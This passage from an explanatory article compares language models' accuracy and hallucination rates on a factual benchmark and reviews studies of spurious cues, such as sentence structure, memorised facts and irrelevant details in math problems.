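| Gemini 3.1 Pro (spring 2026) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
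| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave far more wrong answers. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about six in seven rather than declining, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for about half. The contrast is larger in the last two rows, where Claude Fable 5.1 would get about 94 more questions right per 1,000 than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about 174 more wrong.

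Whether Carbon or Fable is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. The net score gives one point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer, and Carbon scores higher on it. With no deduction, Fable scores higher, and the two would tie at a deduction of about 0.54 points. A person who can easily check each answer might reasonably prefer Fable, and a person who can't should prefer Carbon.

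The hallucination rate can also mislead, because its denominator is the number of questions a model failed to answer correctly, which shrinks as the model learns more. In September, on the same version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable gave wrong answers to similar shares of all questions, 22% and 24%, but Fable's hallucination rate was much higher because it had a smaller denominator. A model can also get a low rate by answering almost no questions. The lowest rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The lowest in October was 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon wasn't among the top three net scores, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%.

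Knowledge has clearly grown over this period. The best accuracy rose from 39% in the original study to 67% within a year, on questions filtered to be hard for the models of the time. Errors have not fallen at the same rate. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a net score of 13 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Grok 4's accuracy was 39%, so Gemini 3 Pro must have answered about 53% correctly and 40% wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had about the same accuracy and roughly half as many wrong answers. The main change was in which questions the model answered, which suggests later training more than a larger store of facts.

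Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two Nvidia models did unusually well for their size. Nemotron Nano 9B V2 is a hybrid with only a few attention layers, while Llama Nemotron Super 49B derives from a transformer. Because the two differ in architecture but share a developer, Nvidia's training methods are a likelier explanation for their results than the token mixer.

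None of the leading results can be credited to attention or blamed on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the full designs of their models, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them differ in their token mixers at all. Post-training differs too, and the example of o4-mini and the small GPT-5 shows how much the error rate can vary between models with similar accuracy. The label on a result may even cover more than one network. Artificial Analysis lists some Claude results with a "fallback", in one case naming another model, so a second model may have supplied some of the answers. (There are smaller concerns about the test itself. GPT-5 helped to write and filter the questions, and a Gemini model grades the answers.)

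With a search engine, a model can look up a long-tail fact instead of recalling it. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying a relevant document made a model less dependent on how often the fact had occurred in training. But the model must then read the document, which is the task that has given recurrent models the most trouble, and it can make faithfulness errors. A high score with search is therefore little evidence of what a model remembers, and good recall is little evidence that it reads faithfully. Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite (2025) accordingly gives separate scores for recall from memory, search, and answers based on a supplied document. No model reached 70% overall when it launched.

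### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Larger models have largely stopped failing on some older spurious patterns, such as word overlap, partly because pretraining helped them learn from the few counterexamples in their training data. A pattern with no counterexamples is a harder test. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created one in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by linking a sentence's grammatical structure to its subject matter.

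The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of transformers, on about 21,600 statements of fact. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, the models were trained to link Paris with its country by a statement that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. Statements about the genre of a creative work were just as vague but had a different structure, with an aside between dashes. The researchers then tested whether the models could still name the country when the question used the genre structure. In other tests, they replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, or paraphrased the whole sentence.

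| Wording of the test | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Antonyms, same structure | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Structure from another subject | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Larger models handled paraphrases much better, but the borrowed structure lowered scores as much at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion. Both structures express the same vague relation, so the drop is good evidence that the models had learned to use structure as a clue to the kind of answer. The high scores with antonyms suggest that changing the meaning mattered less than changing the structure.

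The paper also describes a model that still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the structure of a sensible question but no meaning. This example is weaker evidence. In the experiment, such nonsense cut accuracy to between 13% and 24%, so the models didn't rely on structure alone.

The training data also linked structure and subject perfectly, so relying on the link never increased the models' training error. The experiment therefore shows that neither 13 billion parameters nor earlier pretraining on trillions of tokens prevents a transformer from taking a shortcut that its data allow. It can't show how common such shortcuts are after ordinary training.

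Shaib and colleagues tested finished models on existing datasets. In one test, models classified short messages as positive or negative, and the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar instructions after replacing some words with synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with the familiar instructions and 36% with the unfamiliar ones. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% and 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

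These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the researchers defined familiar instructions. They counted an instruction as familiar for a given message if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model had answered wrongly. The unfamiliar group therefore contains only cases the model had already failed, and a model that was inconsistent for any reason would do worse on them. The samples may also be tiny, since all of Llama 4's scores with familiar instructions are multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on these datasets, and they didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

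### Remembered facts and irrelevant details

Scale can also create a spurious pattern. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters, on whether one sentence implies another. The models were more likely to answer yes if the second sentence was a fact they had memorised, even when the first gave no support for it. For instance, a model might answer that "Einstein visited Ulm" implies "Einstein was born in Ulm" because the second statement is true. With this clue removed, the models also tended to answer yes if the second sentence had a more common verb phrase than the first.

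A small model that had never learned where Einstein was born couldn't make the first mistake. Larger models can find clues in their own knowledge, whereas the older inference models found them in the habits of crowd workers. Similarly, larger versions of Pythia scored lower on the altered proverbs in MemoTrap, presumably because they had learned more proverbs. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the effect, but a model with more knowledge has more opportunities to substitute it for the text.

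Mathematics problems test the same kind of neglect more strictly, because the right answer doesn't depend on judgement. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned grade-school problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers usually lowered scores somewhat, even though the problems required the same reasoning. This suggests that the models had partly memorised the original problems or similar ones.

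Adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five and answered 185. Most school problems contain only relevant numbers, so using all of them works in training but fails here. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the original problems to 63% on those with irrelevant details. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from about 95% to 77%, while that of Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, fell by more than 60 percentage points.

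The smaller loss for o1-preview suggests that writing out intermediate steps helps a model ignore irrelevant details, though o1-preview also differed from GPT-4o in its training. Worked examples helped surprisingly little, and the models still tended to use the extra detail even when the prompt contained eight correct solutions to versions of the same problem without it. Current reasoning models are much stronger at mathematics, so the 2024 scores aren't a reliable measure of how often they make this mistake.
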